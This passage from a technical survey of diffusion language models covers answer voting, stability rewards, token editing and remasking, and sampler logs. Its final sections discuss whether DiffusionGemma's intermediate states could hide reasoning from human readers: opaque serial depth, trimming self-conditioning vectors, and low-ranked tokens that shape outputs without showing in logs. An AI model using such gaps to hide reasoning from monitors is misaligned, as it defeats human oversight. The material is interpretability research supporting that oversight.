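where $a_k$ is the answer at step $k$ of $T$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that step. With equal weights, the vote did worse than simply taking LLaDA-8B-Instruct's last answer in eight of twelve combinations of benchmark and length. On Countdown at 512 tokens, accuracy fell from 16.4% to 11.3%. Weights that grow exponentially towards the end, $w_k\propto e^{5k/T}$, worked best and raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

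The final rate is on average 7.8 points below the ever-pass rate across those twelve combinations, and the best vote closed about a fifth of that gap. For GSM8K at 128 tokens, it recovered 1.6 of 12 points. The frequency of an intermediate answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

The exponential vote also gives little weight to early steps. In a 64-step run, the last nine steps carry just over half the total weight, so an answer that holds for all nine wins regardless of what came before. The vote did recover the correct answer to the lemonade problem, where the wrong value appeared only at step 62. Equal weights count early answers, including mistakes, as much as later ones.

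Voting over intermediate answers fails when few of them are correct. On Sudoku puzzles, fewer than 5% of LLaDA's intermediate answers were correct, and at 512 tokens voting lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 2.8%.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix-Denoising Consistency*, repeated the vote on Dream-7B, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5. When the models denoised the whole answer as one block, voting barely improved accuracy in most settings. LLaDA-8B scored 58.3% on GSM8K at 128 tokens both with and without the exponential vote. LLaDA performs poorly when run this way, with accuracy falling to 18.9% at 512 tokens, so the researchers also tested blocks of 32 tokens. With these smaller blocks, the vote raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy on GSM8K at 128 tokens from 72.3% to 73.6%, close to the original gain, but slightly lowered its accuracy on MATH500, from 32.2% to 31.8%.

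A vote within one run can only choose among the answers that run produced. Ichihara and colleagues therefore kept the first 10%, 50% or 90% of a finished text, masked the rest, had the model rewrite it, and took a vote among the three new answers. With a single block, this raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 58.3% to 65.9%. When half the text was kept, the model reproduced correct answers 94% of the time and wrong ones only 37% of the time, so an answer that survived rewriting was more likely to be correct. With 32-token blocks, those rates were 98% and 87%, and the accuracy gain shrank to 1.5 points, so how well stability indicates correctness evidently depends heavily on the sampler's settings.

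### Measuring stability

To measure how much the answer varies within a run, Wang and colleagues defined *temporal semantic entropy*, or TSE. It groups the intermediate answers into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$ with the same meaning, so that "0.5" and "1/2" would count as one answer, and applies the usual entropy formula:

$$\mathrm{TSE}=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_j\log P_j,\qquad P_j=\sum_{x\in C_j}p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the weight of an intermediate answer $x$. If all steps count equally, $P_j$ is just the share of steps that gave answer $j$. Here are some invented runs of eight steps, for a question whose correct answer is 25.

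| Answers at steps 1 to 8 | TSE |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 |
| 25, 2, 25, 2, 25, 2, 25, 2 | 0.69 |
| 18, 25, 25, 2, 25, 7, 2, 2 | 1.26 |

TSE doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so a run that changes its answer once, halfway through, scores the same as one that switches back and forth seven times. It also doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a run that gives the same wrong answer at every step gets the best possible score.

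Even so, TSE was lower on average when LLaDA's final answer was correct than when it was wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to flag unreliable answers, without training a detector on trajectories as some other groups do. One of its scores counts how often the top prediction at each position changes between steps, which does distinguish a single switch from repeated ones. Another averages the difference in meaning between the intermediate texts and the final one. Across four models and eight datasets, a method that combined this difference with the model's probabilities came close to the best methods that generate many answers, with up to 100 times less computational overhead.

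### Rewarding stability

Wang and colleagues then used stability as a training reward. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward of −TSE, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. This method needs no answer key. The reward calculation leaves out the first half of the steps, where predictions are rough, and any prediction without an extractable answer. The run in the table that switches from 25 to 2 halfway would therefore get a perfect reward.

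The gains were uneven. On Countdown, accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 points over three lengths, compared with 15.1 for a method that rewards correct answers. On GSM8K, it rose by 2.0 points at 128 tokens and by 0.1 at the two longer lengths. The researchers tested the model every 100 training steps from step 600 to step 8,000 and reported the best result. This can turn noise into small gains, so the gains of 0.1 mean little, but the Countdown gain is far too large to explain that way. When they trained one model on all four tasks together, however, the Countdown gain at 256 tokens fell from 33.6 points to 5.5.

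Adding a reward for correct answers usually helped further. On Sudoku at 512 tokens, accuracy was 5.5% before this training, 3.3% after training for stability alone, 12.7% for correctness alone, and 16.6% for both. Stability seems to be a useful extra reward when something else penalises stable mistakes.

Rewarding stability might also make the trajectory less informative. A change of answer is a sign of uncertainty, and a model trained to avoid changes could change its answer less often even when it is wrong. This is an inference, but the ever-pass rates after training partly test it.

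| MATH500, 128 tokens | Final | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, no extra training | 27.4% | 40.2% |
| Trained for stability | 30.6% | 33.4% |
| Trained for stability and correctness | 31.2% | 43.6% |

The model trained only for stability ended on the right answer more often than the original but produced it less often along the way. The same happened on MATH500 at the two longer lengths. This may be because the reward makes the model settle on an answer sooner and produce fewer alternatives. But Wang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the trained versions on worked solutions, which may also have changed the ever-pass rate. And on Countdown at 128 tokens, the ever-pass rate rose from 28.1% to 44.1% after training for stability alone. A direct test would compare how well TSE separates right from wrong answers before and after training.

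Training on a similar reward is known to narrow the range of answers that ordinary language models give. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) discusses rewarding a model's answers for agreeing with the majority of its other answers to the same question. This reward reinforces the answer the model already gives most often, so without a countermeasure the model collapses onto that answer, even if it is wrong.

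## How often written tokens are withdrawn or replaced: LLaDA2.1 and DiffusionGemma

A sampler that never withdraws a token can't undo a contradiction. If LLaDA writes "New Angeles", both words stay on the canvas and every later prediction depends on them.

In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao (2026) measured how much one word can affect the prediction of another in LLaDA2.1-mini, a successor of LLaDA that can edit its own text. The test sentence was "I went to [X] and visited the [mask] Tower". The model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 97% when X was "France", 82% when X was masked, and 33% when X was "banana". When X was "Japan", it gave "Tokyo" 91%. Plausible mistakes are worse than absurd ones because the model continues them sensibly. If "Japan" is wrong, "Tokyo" will be wrong too, and each word then makes the other look right.

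### From random remasking to token editing

Early samplers that could revise committed tokens did so by turning them back into masks. The best known is ReMDM, from *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025). In its simplest form, it gives every committed token the same small chance of being remasked at each step, whether or not the token is correct. If a canvas has 90 correct tokens and 10 wrong ones, a 10% chance remasks an average of nine correct tokens and one wrong one in a step.

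Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, trained a model called RemeDi to choose which tokens to keep. RemeDi starts from LLaDA and has a second set of layers that gives every position a confidence score. During training, they masked some tokens and replaced others with random ones, and the scoring layers learned to score intact tokens high and replaced tokens low. At each step of generation, the sampler keeps a preset number of the highest-scoring positions and masks the rest. This number grows until the text is complete. In one example, RemeDi wrote "left for the pies", withdrew "left" and later wrote "used" in its place.

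LLaDA2.1 replaces the suspect word directly, with no mask in between. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, describe two versions of the model, with 16 billion parameters (mini) and 100 billion (flash). They introduced editing largely for speed, because a sampler can write uncertain words sooner if it can repair them later. At each pass, the sampler finds two sets of positions:

$$\Gamma_t=\{i : x_t^i=\mathrm{M},\ p_\theta(v_t^i\mid x_t)>\tau_{\text{mask}}\}$$

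$$\Delta_t=\{i : x_t^i\neq v_t^i,\ p_\theta(v_t^i\mid x_t)>\tau_{\text{edit}}\}$$

$x_t^i$ is the current token at position $i$, M is the mask, and $v_t^i$ is the model's top prediction for that position. The sampler fills the positions in $\Gamma_t$ and edits those in $\Delta_t$, writing $v_t^i$ in both cases. Taken literally, the formula for $\Delta_t$ also includes masked positions, so the fill threshold $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ would have no effect whenever the edit threshold $\tau_{\text{edit}}$ is lower. Yao says that only visible tokens are edited, which must be the intended rule.

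The model works through the text in blocks, typically of 32 tokens. If too few masked positions pass the threshold, the sampler still fills those with the highest confidence so that it always makes progress. It therefore sometimes writes a word to which the model assigns a low probability. The sampler moves to the next block once the current one has no masks left and no edits are due.

The recommended "Quality Mode" for LLaDA2.1-mini uses a fill threshold of 70% and an edit threshold of 50%. "Speedy Mode" lowers the fill threshold. In the 100-billion-parameter version, this raised the average number of tokens per pass from 3.64 to 5.93 and lowered the average benchmark score from 73.5 to 72.3.

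Take "Her flight landed in [mask] [mask]" again, with a fill threshold of 35%, an edit threshold of 50% and invented probabilities.

| Pass | Canvas before | Relevant predictions | Canvas after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | landed in [mask] [mask] | "New" 60%, "Angeles" 40% | landed in New Angeles |
| 2 | landed in New Angeles | "Los" 95%, "York" 48% | landed in Los Angeles |
| 3 | landed in Los Angeles | "Los" 99%, "Angeles" 99% | unchanged |

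The final text contains no trace of "New". A log of all the canvases would show the change from "New" to "Los", but not that "York" came within two percentage points of the 55% it needed to replace "Angeles". If "York" had reached 55%, the sampler would have made both edits at once and written "Los York". Edits in the same pass can contradict each other for the same reason that first drafts can.

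Bie and colleagues also describe an optional setting in which the model edits earlier blocks after writing later ones. With this setting on, a block's log is incomplete until the model finishes the whole answer.

### How often LLaDA2.1 edits, and what goes wrong

In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) counted the edits that LLaDA2.1-mini made in Quality Mode, with editing of earlier blocks turned off.

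| Benchmark | Tokens per answer | Edits per answer | Edits per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 113 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 113 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| CMATH (elementary math in Chinese) | 280 | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 5,585 | 130.2 | 2.3 |

The model therefore made one edit for every 22 to 43 tokens of finished text. These edits are separate from corrections that the model writes out in its answer. When asked which area of eastern Canada, besides Newfoundland, shares its name with a dog breed, LLaDA2.1-mini wrote 7,819 tokens about ice hockey teams, repeatedly contradicting and restating itself, and never answered. That run had only 59 edits, or 0.75 per 100 tokens. Almost all of its changes of direction are in the final text.

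Some wrong answers follow correct reasoning. In *Targeted Remasking*, LLaDA2.1-mini got 194 of CMATH's 1,098 problems wrong. In 155 of those, its reasoning reached the right answer but its final answer was different. The model added digits in 44 cases (188 instead of 18), dropped digits in 26 (2 instead of 32) and changed a single digit in 14. In one problem from the other study, a bus covers 480 km in 8 hours and the model has to find how far it travels in 24. The model calculated 60 × 24 = 1440 but gave 4440 as its final answer. It made 17 edits in that 164-token response.

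Editing may not have caused all of these errors. The classification only compares the reasoning with the final answer. It doesn't identify the step at which the wrong digit appeared, and the sampler could have written it when it first filled the gap. Yao does trace one error to an edit, in a reading-comprehension question whose answer is 857. The sampler wrote "8" when the model gave it a probability of only 11%. While the next two digits were still masked, the model's probability for "6" rose to 64%, so the sampler replaced the correct "8" and the answer became 657.

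Editing also can't easily repair an extra digit. An edit swaps one token for another in the same place, so it can turn 4440 into 1440. Turning 11770 into 1170 would require moving every later token one place to the left.

The error count depends heavily on the set-up. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) ran the same model on CMATH with the same thresholds but different software and a different prompt, and the model scored 92.3% instead of 82.3%, or about 85 errors instead of 194. The 155 corrupted answers therefore show that this kind of error happens, but they are a poor estimate of how common it is.

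One possible cause is the training. LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by correcting random tokens, such as "banana" in place of "capital", whereas its own mistakes are usually plausible. Yao therefore briefly trained the model further on its own mistakes. Accuracy on CMATH rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, while edits fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per 100 tokens. On AIME 2025, edits per problem fell from 130 to 86 and accuracy stayed at 9 out of 30, so at least a third of the original edits were evidently not needed to reach that score. Yao did not give a comparison model the same extra training with random errors, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole improvement.

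### Withdrawing a word instead of replacing it

LLaDA2.1's editing rule can leave an obvious mistake in place. In "He felt very purple", the model gave "purple" a probability of 0.002%, "sad" 12% and "happy" 11%. The sampler would keep "purple" because no alternative reached 50%. A word's survival therefore shows only that no single alternative had more than half the probability.

*Remask, Don't Replace* proposes masking a word again whenever its own probability falls below a threshold, set at 70% in the main experiments. Later passes fill the gap as usual, when more of the surrounding text may be in place. To prevent endless loops, the sampler can remask each position at most three times, and no more than half of the eligible positions in one step.

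The three rules leave different evidence in a log.

| Rule | What happens on the canvas | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | One word replaces another in a single step | The new word's probability was above the edit threshold |
| Remasking by probability | A word gives way to a mask, and a word returns later | The old word's probability had fallen below the threshold |
| Random remasking | The same | Nothing about the model's confidence in the old word |

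Yao compared several revision rules on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. LLaDA2.1-mini scored 86.6% without revision and 89.5% with its normal editing. Masking the same suspect tokens instead of replacing them made almost no difference, at 89.8%. When the sampler selected tokens whose own probability was low, it scored 89.4% by replacing them and 91.1% by masking them. Masking low-probability tokens took more than twice as many passes as normal editing. It also improved scores on most of 17 benchmarks, by up to 3.7 points, but CMATH rose by only 0.1 points, whereas *Targeted Remasking* reported a gain of 5.9.

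Most withdrawn tokens come back unchanged. With a stricter threshold of 90%, only 1.2% of the masked positions on GSM8K ended up with a different token. A log of remasking can therefore contain many withdrawals that changed nothing. To find actual revisions, a reader has to compare the token at each position before and after it was masked.

### When remasking helps

In *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (June 2026) tested three remasking methods on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B, neither of which was trained to revise. They compared these methods with Fast-dLLM, a sampler that writes every prediction above a confidence threshold and never withdraws one. Earlier studies had mostly compared remasking with samplers that write a fixed number of tokens per step, so some of the reported gains could have come from the threshold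 rather than from remasking.

With blocks of 32 tokens, the usual setting, remasking made little difference. The strongest method, WINO, beat Fast-dLLM's best accuracy by about 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, which is within the margin of error. With blocks of 128 tokens, its advantage grew to 1.3 and 1.5 points, but it was still less accurate than Fast-dLLM with 32-token blocks, so remasking mostly recovered accuracy lost by using longer blocks.

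Frković and colleagues checked whether WINO was withdrawing the wrong tokens. WINO estimates what the model would predict at a position if that position alone were masked. They compared this estimate with the exact calculation, which needs a separate pass for each position, and the top predictions agreed more than 96% of the time. Accuracy on HumanEval was also about the same with either method. When WINO instead used the model's probability for the visible token, remasking brought no gain. This fits the earlier evidence that LLaDA's outputs at visible positions are a poor guide to errors.

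After a token was withdrawn, LLaDA wrote the same token again 75% to 90% of the time, and Dream 80% to 95%. Masking the neighbouring words as well didn't help, and it often made the same token even more likely to return, so the repetition came from the model itself rather than from later words it had chosen to fit the token. The rate was nearly the same whether the final answer was right or wrong, so a reader couldn't use it to spot failures.

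Remasking helped more when the first draft was worse. With a sampler that fills positions in a partly random order, WINO raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average, using about two extra passes.

In October, *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) reported much larger gains on logic puzzles. Its sampler has the model fill in the whole canvas, masks a random selection of positions, and has the model fill them in again. It repeats this correction round until the text stops changing or a limit is reached, then does the same with a smaller share of positions masked. A small model trained on hard Sudoku puzzles solved 19.7% of them with one correction round per masking level, and 93.5% with up to 256. On 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many short logical conditions at once, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 98.5%.

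The improvement depended on choosing positions at random. In a version of the Sudoku model with extra training in correction, 16 times as much computation raised accuracy from 65.8% to 97.5% with random remasking, but only from 68.7% to 69.6% when the sampler remasked the least confident tokens. This is probably because a confidence-based rule never remasks a wrong digit if the model is confident in it. Sudoku also suits this method because the other cells in a row, column or box narrow down the missing digit, while ordinary prose rarely restricts a missing word as much.

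The method also has some benefit on ordinary tasks. LLaDA2.1-mini scored 85.4% on the programming benchmark HumanEval+, compared with a published Quality Mode score of 82.9%, a difference of only four problems out of 164. In Yao's GSM8K comparison, random remasking scored 91.3%, about the same as remasking by probability, but took five times as many passes.

These results are compatible because remasking helps little with a model that mostly repeats itself, more with a model trained to correct errors, and most on puzzles where the rest of the canvas exposes a mistake. The method with the largest gains chooses which tokens to withdraw at random, so its withdrawals are the least informative to a reader.

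### Withdrawals in DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma's sampler chooses the accepted positions from scratch at every step, so it doesn't need a separate editing rule. In June 2026, Asaria and colleagues used their log of the accepted positions and entropies at each call to measure how often the sampler drops a position it had previously accepted.

The experiment covered six kinds of task: math problems, code completion, writing short programs, factual questions, open-ended instructions and structured data in JSON. Each kind had 20 prompts, each run with five random seeds, for 600 generations in all.

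The sampler withdrew an accepted position 4,524 times, an average of 7.5 per generation. Revision was common but very uneven, and few generations were close to that average. The median was only 2 withdrawals, and 220 generations had none, so the half of the generations with the most withdrawals must account for at least 96% of the total.

The team also used the log to ask whether DiffusionGemma writes from left to right. They compared each token's position with the call at which the sampler first accepted it, using Kendall's $\tau_b$:

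$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N(N-T)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs of tokens in the answer. $C$ counts the pairs whose left token came first, $D$ those whose right token came first, and $T$ those accepted in the same call. A score of 1 means strict left-to-right order, and 0 means no tendency either way.

| Task | $\tau_b$ | Pairs accepted together | Left token first, among other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
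| Math (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 28% | 80% |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 49% | 80% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19% | 84% |
| Factual questions | 0.46 | 50% | 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% | 77% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 72% | 46% |

The last column is estimated from the two before it. DiffusionGemma has a moderate tendency to write from left to right in five of the six tasks. It has practically none for JSON, perhaps because the format fixes many of the brackets and labels in advance.

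### Ways to misread the log

Tokens accepted in the same call count as ties, which lower the order score. If the sampler accepts the first two tokens of a four-token answer together and then the last two together, the order is as close to left-to-right as two batches allow, but the score is 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82. Because DiffusionGemma accepts many tokens per call (about 25 in the math problems), its scores understate how closely it follows left-to-right order between calls. The log doesn't record any order within a call.

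Padding has an even larger effect. The model's predictions of padding at the end of the canvas quickly reach high confidence, so the sampler accepts those positions first. Including them gives an order score of about −0.9, which makes DiffusionGemma appear to write backwards. Asaria and colleagues excluded padding from their order scores.

Grouping tokens can also create an apparent pattern. After an earlier run with two seeds, the team concluded that the model writes in blocks of 16 tokens, the group size they had chosen for the analysis. When they tried several sizes on the math problems, the score rose smoothly from 0.59 for groups of 4 to 0.91 for groups of 64, with no jump at 16. Larger groups look more orderly because the score doesn't count disorder within a group.

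Pooling different tasks can also mislead. The team tested whether low entropy at acceptance predicts a correct answer. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.75 for math, where the third of the answers with the lowest entropy were all correct, compared with 62% of the third with the highest. For factual questions it was 0.47. Pooling the tasks gave 0.44, which wrongly suggests that answers with lower entropy are more often wrong. The tasks differ in both difficulty and typical entropy, and pooling mixes those differences with the relationship between entropy and correctness within each task.

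### Rewrites that the log misses

The number of withdrawals can be higher or lower than the number of words that changed. A withdrawn position may later receive the same word again, as usually happens in LLaDA and Dream, so 4,524 is too high as a count of changed words.

A word can also change without a withdrawal, because the sampler redraws the tokens at accepted positions. If it accepts a position at step 3 with "cat" and again at step 4 with "dog", the log has no withdrawal. Asaria and colleagues did not check whether accepted positions kept their tokens, so the 220 generations without withdrawals may contain rewritten words.

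Random variation between draws probably causes few of these silent rewrites. Average entropy at first acceptance was between 0.002 and 0.012, depending on the task. A position with 99.9% probability on one token and 0.1% on another has an entropy of about 0.008, and two draws from that distribution differ only 0.2% of the time. A silent rewrite is more likely when the model switches from near certainty about one token to near certainty about another between two steps. The recorded entropies don't show how often this happens, because entropy can be equally low before and after the switch.

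A change can also go unnoticed at the end of the run, because DiffusionGemma's final text consists of the model's top predictions at the last step, which may differ from the tokens the sampler last accepted. The log omits any draft that the sampler never accepted, even if it was the top prediction for several steps.

Recording the token at every accepted position would reveal the silent rewrites and take at most 4,608 bits per call, less than one kilobyte.

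## Can the states between DiffusionGemma's steps be read as words?

Even a complete log of DiffusionGemma's canvases would leave out the self-conditioning vectors, which carry the model's probabilities from one step to the next. If the model did some of its reasoning in those vectors, a reader couldn't follow it from the canvases alone.

Engels and colleagues investigated this in a June 2026 audit by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers and its text diffusion team. They distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has *variable transparency* if people can understand snapshots of its computation, and *algorithmic transparency* if people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how it arrived at its output. Someone with hourly photographs of a busy whiteboard might be able to read every word without knowing which line led to which. Of the four tests, variable transparency corresponds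 to being readable and algorithmic transparency to being sufficient.

The audit found good evidence of variable transparency. But in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), the same team judged the model less algorithmically transparent than a comparable autoregressive one, because any token on a canvas may have influenced any other, whereas an autoregressive model produces each token from a known stretch of earlier text. The developers went further than the audit in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, writing that such analyses show that the model's "algorithmic transparency" is preserved.

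### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a measure of how much reasoning a model could do without people being able to read it. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without passing through a state people can read. Calculations that can run at the same time count once, so adding four numbers has a depth of two (two pairs are added at once, then their sums). Gemma 4 writes a readable token after every pass, so the count restarts there and its depth is at most 21,235. If the states between DiffusionGemma's steps are unreadable, a chain can run through all 48 possible steps, and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If they are readable, the count restarts at every step, and the bound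 is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

These ratios are rough. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would bring 28.6 down to between 7 and 10. The figures also come from an automatic calculator, which gave results about 28% higher than hand calculations when Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested it on an earlier family of Gemma models. In mixture-of-experts models, the calculator also counts a sorting operation that doesn't add real depth. The decision to call the states readable or unreadable, which the calculator takes as an input, matters more than any of these problems.

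### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

The vectors are readable in the sense that logging the probabilities shows exactly which tokens went into each vector and in what proportions. But the list for each position has 262,144 entries, far too many for a person to read.

Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether the model needs the whole list. In one version of the experiment they kept only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. In another they kept every token above a fixed probability. The kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, and the program divided what was left equally among all the other tokens:

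$$p'_v=\begin{cases}p_v & \text{if } v\in K\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\sum_{u\in K}p_u}{V-|K|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_v$ is the original probability of token $v$, $K$ is the set of kept tokens and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The program then computed the self-conditioning vector from $p'$ instead of $p$.

Suppose the model gives "New" 55%, "Los" 38% and "San" 2% at some position, with the last 5% spread over other tokens. With a threshold of 3%, "New" and "Los" keep their values, and the remaining 7% is spread evenly over the other 262,142 tokens. "San" now has the same 0.00003% as "tariff", so the vector passed to the next step no longer shows that the model gave "San" 2%.

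The researchers made this cut at every position and every step, then tested the model on programming problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping eight tokens, or every token above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model's scores. Keeping fewer tended to lower them. The equal division may itself lower scores, because such a pattern never appeared in training, so the experiment could overstate how much the model depends on the discarded tokens.

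This intervention is better evidence than a finding that the top tokens look sensible, because the model scored as well without the rest of the list. The cut also leaves much less room for hidden content. A vector of 2,816 numbers takes 45,056 bits to store at 16 bits per number, while eight tokens and their probabilities take at most 272 bits.

The model may not have needed the vectors much on these benchmarks, though. It reasoned at length before answering, and according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, its answers to the science questions average 5,647 tokens in this mode, or about 22 canvases. The model could therefore carry most of its reasoning from one canvas to the next as text. A problem it has to solve within one canvas would be a harder test. Engels and colleagues list finding problems on which the cut fails as an open question.

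Training may also explain part of the result. The fine-tuning toolkit that Google released with the model sets the self-conditioning vectors to zero in half of the training examples. If Google did the same in the original training, the model learned to work without them.

### Sorting the tokens that remain

A short list of tokens helps a reader only if the tokens mean something. To check this, Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each answer ran to at most four canvases, and the model took all 48 steps on each canvas. At every step and position, the researchers compared the kept tokens with the final text and put each token in the first category that fitted. The invented examples below are for the position of "York" in "Her flight landed in New York at noon".

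| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Matches the final token at this position | York |
| Adjacent token | Matches a final token up to 10 positions away | noon |
| Similar to final | Among the 50 tokens with embeddings closest to the final token's | Boston |
| Similar to adjacent | The same, for a final token up to 10 positions away | midnight |
| Other | None of these, so counted as uninterpretable | tariff |

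With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. With the top eight, many tokens at late steps fell into "other".

The difference arises because the model puts nearly all the probability on one token by then. If that token has 99.9%, the other seven share at most 0.1%, and which seven they are is largely arbitrary. If the leading token matches the final text and the other seven don't fit anywhere, 87.5% of the tokens at that position count as uninterpretable, even though almost all the probability is on an ordinary word. The researchers still treat these low-probability tokens as a concern, because they can't rule out that the model uses them to carry information. The threshold removes such tokens without lowering the scores, so the model evidently didn't need them on those benchmarks. Many of these late steps also wouldn't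 happen in normal use, since the model usually stops much earlier.

### What resemblance to the final text measures

The sorting is a better test of whether a token predicts the final text than of whether a person can understand it. Suppose a user asks for a birthday present idea, and "voucher" appears in an intermediate step, but the final answer suggests a scarf. If no nearby word in the answer resembles "voucher", the token goes into "other", although any reader would understand it and learn something from it. The measure therefore counts a discarded idea as unreadable when no trace of it remains in the final text. The audit includes a case like this, in which the model used a digit in a calculation and later replaced it with "Gold".

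*How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* acknowledges the problem. It reports that about 10% of tokens in the early stages were unsorted, and says these "may still be interpretable" as guesses at another meaning of the sentence or as intermediate steps in the reasoning.

The measure can also be too lenient, because common words often fit by chance. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would fit at most 0.4% of the time, since 21 final tokens with 50 similar tokens each cover at most 1,071 of the 262,144 possibilities. But if "the" makes up 5% of a text, at least one of the 20 neighbouring positions will contain it about 64% of the time. LLaDA's early guesses far from any visible text were mostly punctuation and words like "the". If DiffusionGemma's are similar, some of the 85% reflects only how common those tokens are. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect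 by comparing the intermediate tokens with the final answer to a different prompt, but the audit has no such baseline.

If every intermediate token resembled the final text, the score would be high and that would be reassuring about hidden reasoning, but the tokens would contain few ideas that aren't already in the answer. The most informative tokens may be among the fewer than 15% classed as uninterpretable.

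Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is whether people can use a state to answer questions about the model's reasoning. For DiffusionGemma, a researcher could show someone the kept tokens from step 4 and ask which answers the model was considering. A token like "voucher" would be evidence that the state is readable, but a stray "the" would not.

### One token per position

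In August 2026, researchers in a follow-up study found that the harsher cuts had lowered the scores because the model often got stuck repeating the same token and never reached an answer. They tried a gentler sampler, which allowed 96 steps instead of 48, sharpened the probabilities less and lowered the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02. If every position had 99.9% on one token and 0.1% on another, the standard sampler would accept 13 positions per step and the gentler one only 3. The gentler sampler prevented most of the loops, and the model then performed well with only the most probable token kept at each position.

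The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* supports this explanation. Before the training stage that made the model faster, it often fell into loops when limited to 48 steps, and even the released version occasionally repeats a word endlessly. The harsher cuts therefore probably made an existing fault worse, and the lower scores are only weak evidence that the model lost part of its reasoning.

However, the gentler sampler also gives the model more passes over the canvas, so the written tokens could carry the information that the vectors would have carried, only more slowly. The result therefore shows that the model can do without the lower-ranked candidates when it has enough steps, but they may still be useful at normal speed.

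Experiments on other diffusion models suggest that the averaged vectors may help the model choose tokens that fit together. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* tested models that received similar vectors without extra training. The feedback favoured coherent sequences of tokens, and preserving the model's uncertainty did not fully explain its effect on later predictions. In the flight example, the feedback could help the model settle sooner on "New York" as a pair and avoid "New Angeles". This would help a sampler that writes many tokens at once, but it would not involve hidden reasoning about the question.

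### Computing with low-ranked letters

The follow-up researchers also looked for a task in which DiffusionGemma would calculate with candidates other than its top prediction. They asked it to choose a letter from A to W and write it, followed by the letter three places later in the alphabet. A typical answer was "G, J".

In one run, they raised the probability of H at the first position partway through denoising but left G as the top prediction. One step later, the top prediction for the second letter changed from J to K, three places after H. A log of top predictions would contain G followed by K, with nothing to explain the error. Raising the other letters mostly had the same effect, making the letter three places later more likely at the second position.

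The researchers then raised several letters at once. More often than chance would predict, the matching answers all responded more strongly than the other letters did on average. The model can therefore apply the same shift to several candidates in parallel.

This need not involve separate reasoning about each letter. If a model represents the alphabet as 26 points on a circle, moving three places is a rotation by 3/26 of a full turn, or about 42 degrees. Rotation is a linear operation, so for a mixture of G and H,

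$$R(0.7\,g+0.3\,h)=0.7\,R(g)+0.3\,R(h)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the points for the two letters and $R$ is the rotation. The right-hand side is 70% J and 30% K, so a single operation shifts both candidates. The researchers proposed this as a natural mechanism and did not locate it inside the model.

They found no significant effect when the task was to multiply by three or take an absolute value. This fits the explanation, because neither operation works on a mixture in the same way. Multiplying by three would triple each letter's angle on the circle, which is not a linear operation. With absolute values, an equal mixture of −4 and 4 averages to 0, although the answer is 4 for both. These two null results suggest that the ability is narrow, but they can't establish that the model never performs more complicated calculations in parallel.

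The researchers supplied the extra candidates in the letter task, so the task shows what the model can do with them rather than what it normally does. But they found at least one case, a request for a palindrome, in which a candidate that arose without intervention determined the final text. Keeping one token per position can therefore change particular answers while preserving benchmark scores. In all these cases, a person could read the candidates in the probabilities as ordinary letters and words.

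### Would the vectors stay readable in other models?

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion in November. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* classifies DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque depth. Under its rule, a state counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and still treats it as that kind of material. The states of LLaDA and Dream qualify because these models pass only tokens and masks between steps. DiffusionGemma passes a weighted sum of embeddings, which has no clear counterpart in language, so its states don't qualify. Even if the sum happened to equal the embedding of "York", it would represent a blend of plausible words rather than the word "York" in a sentence.

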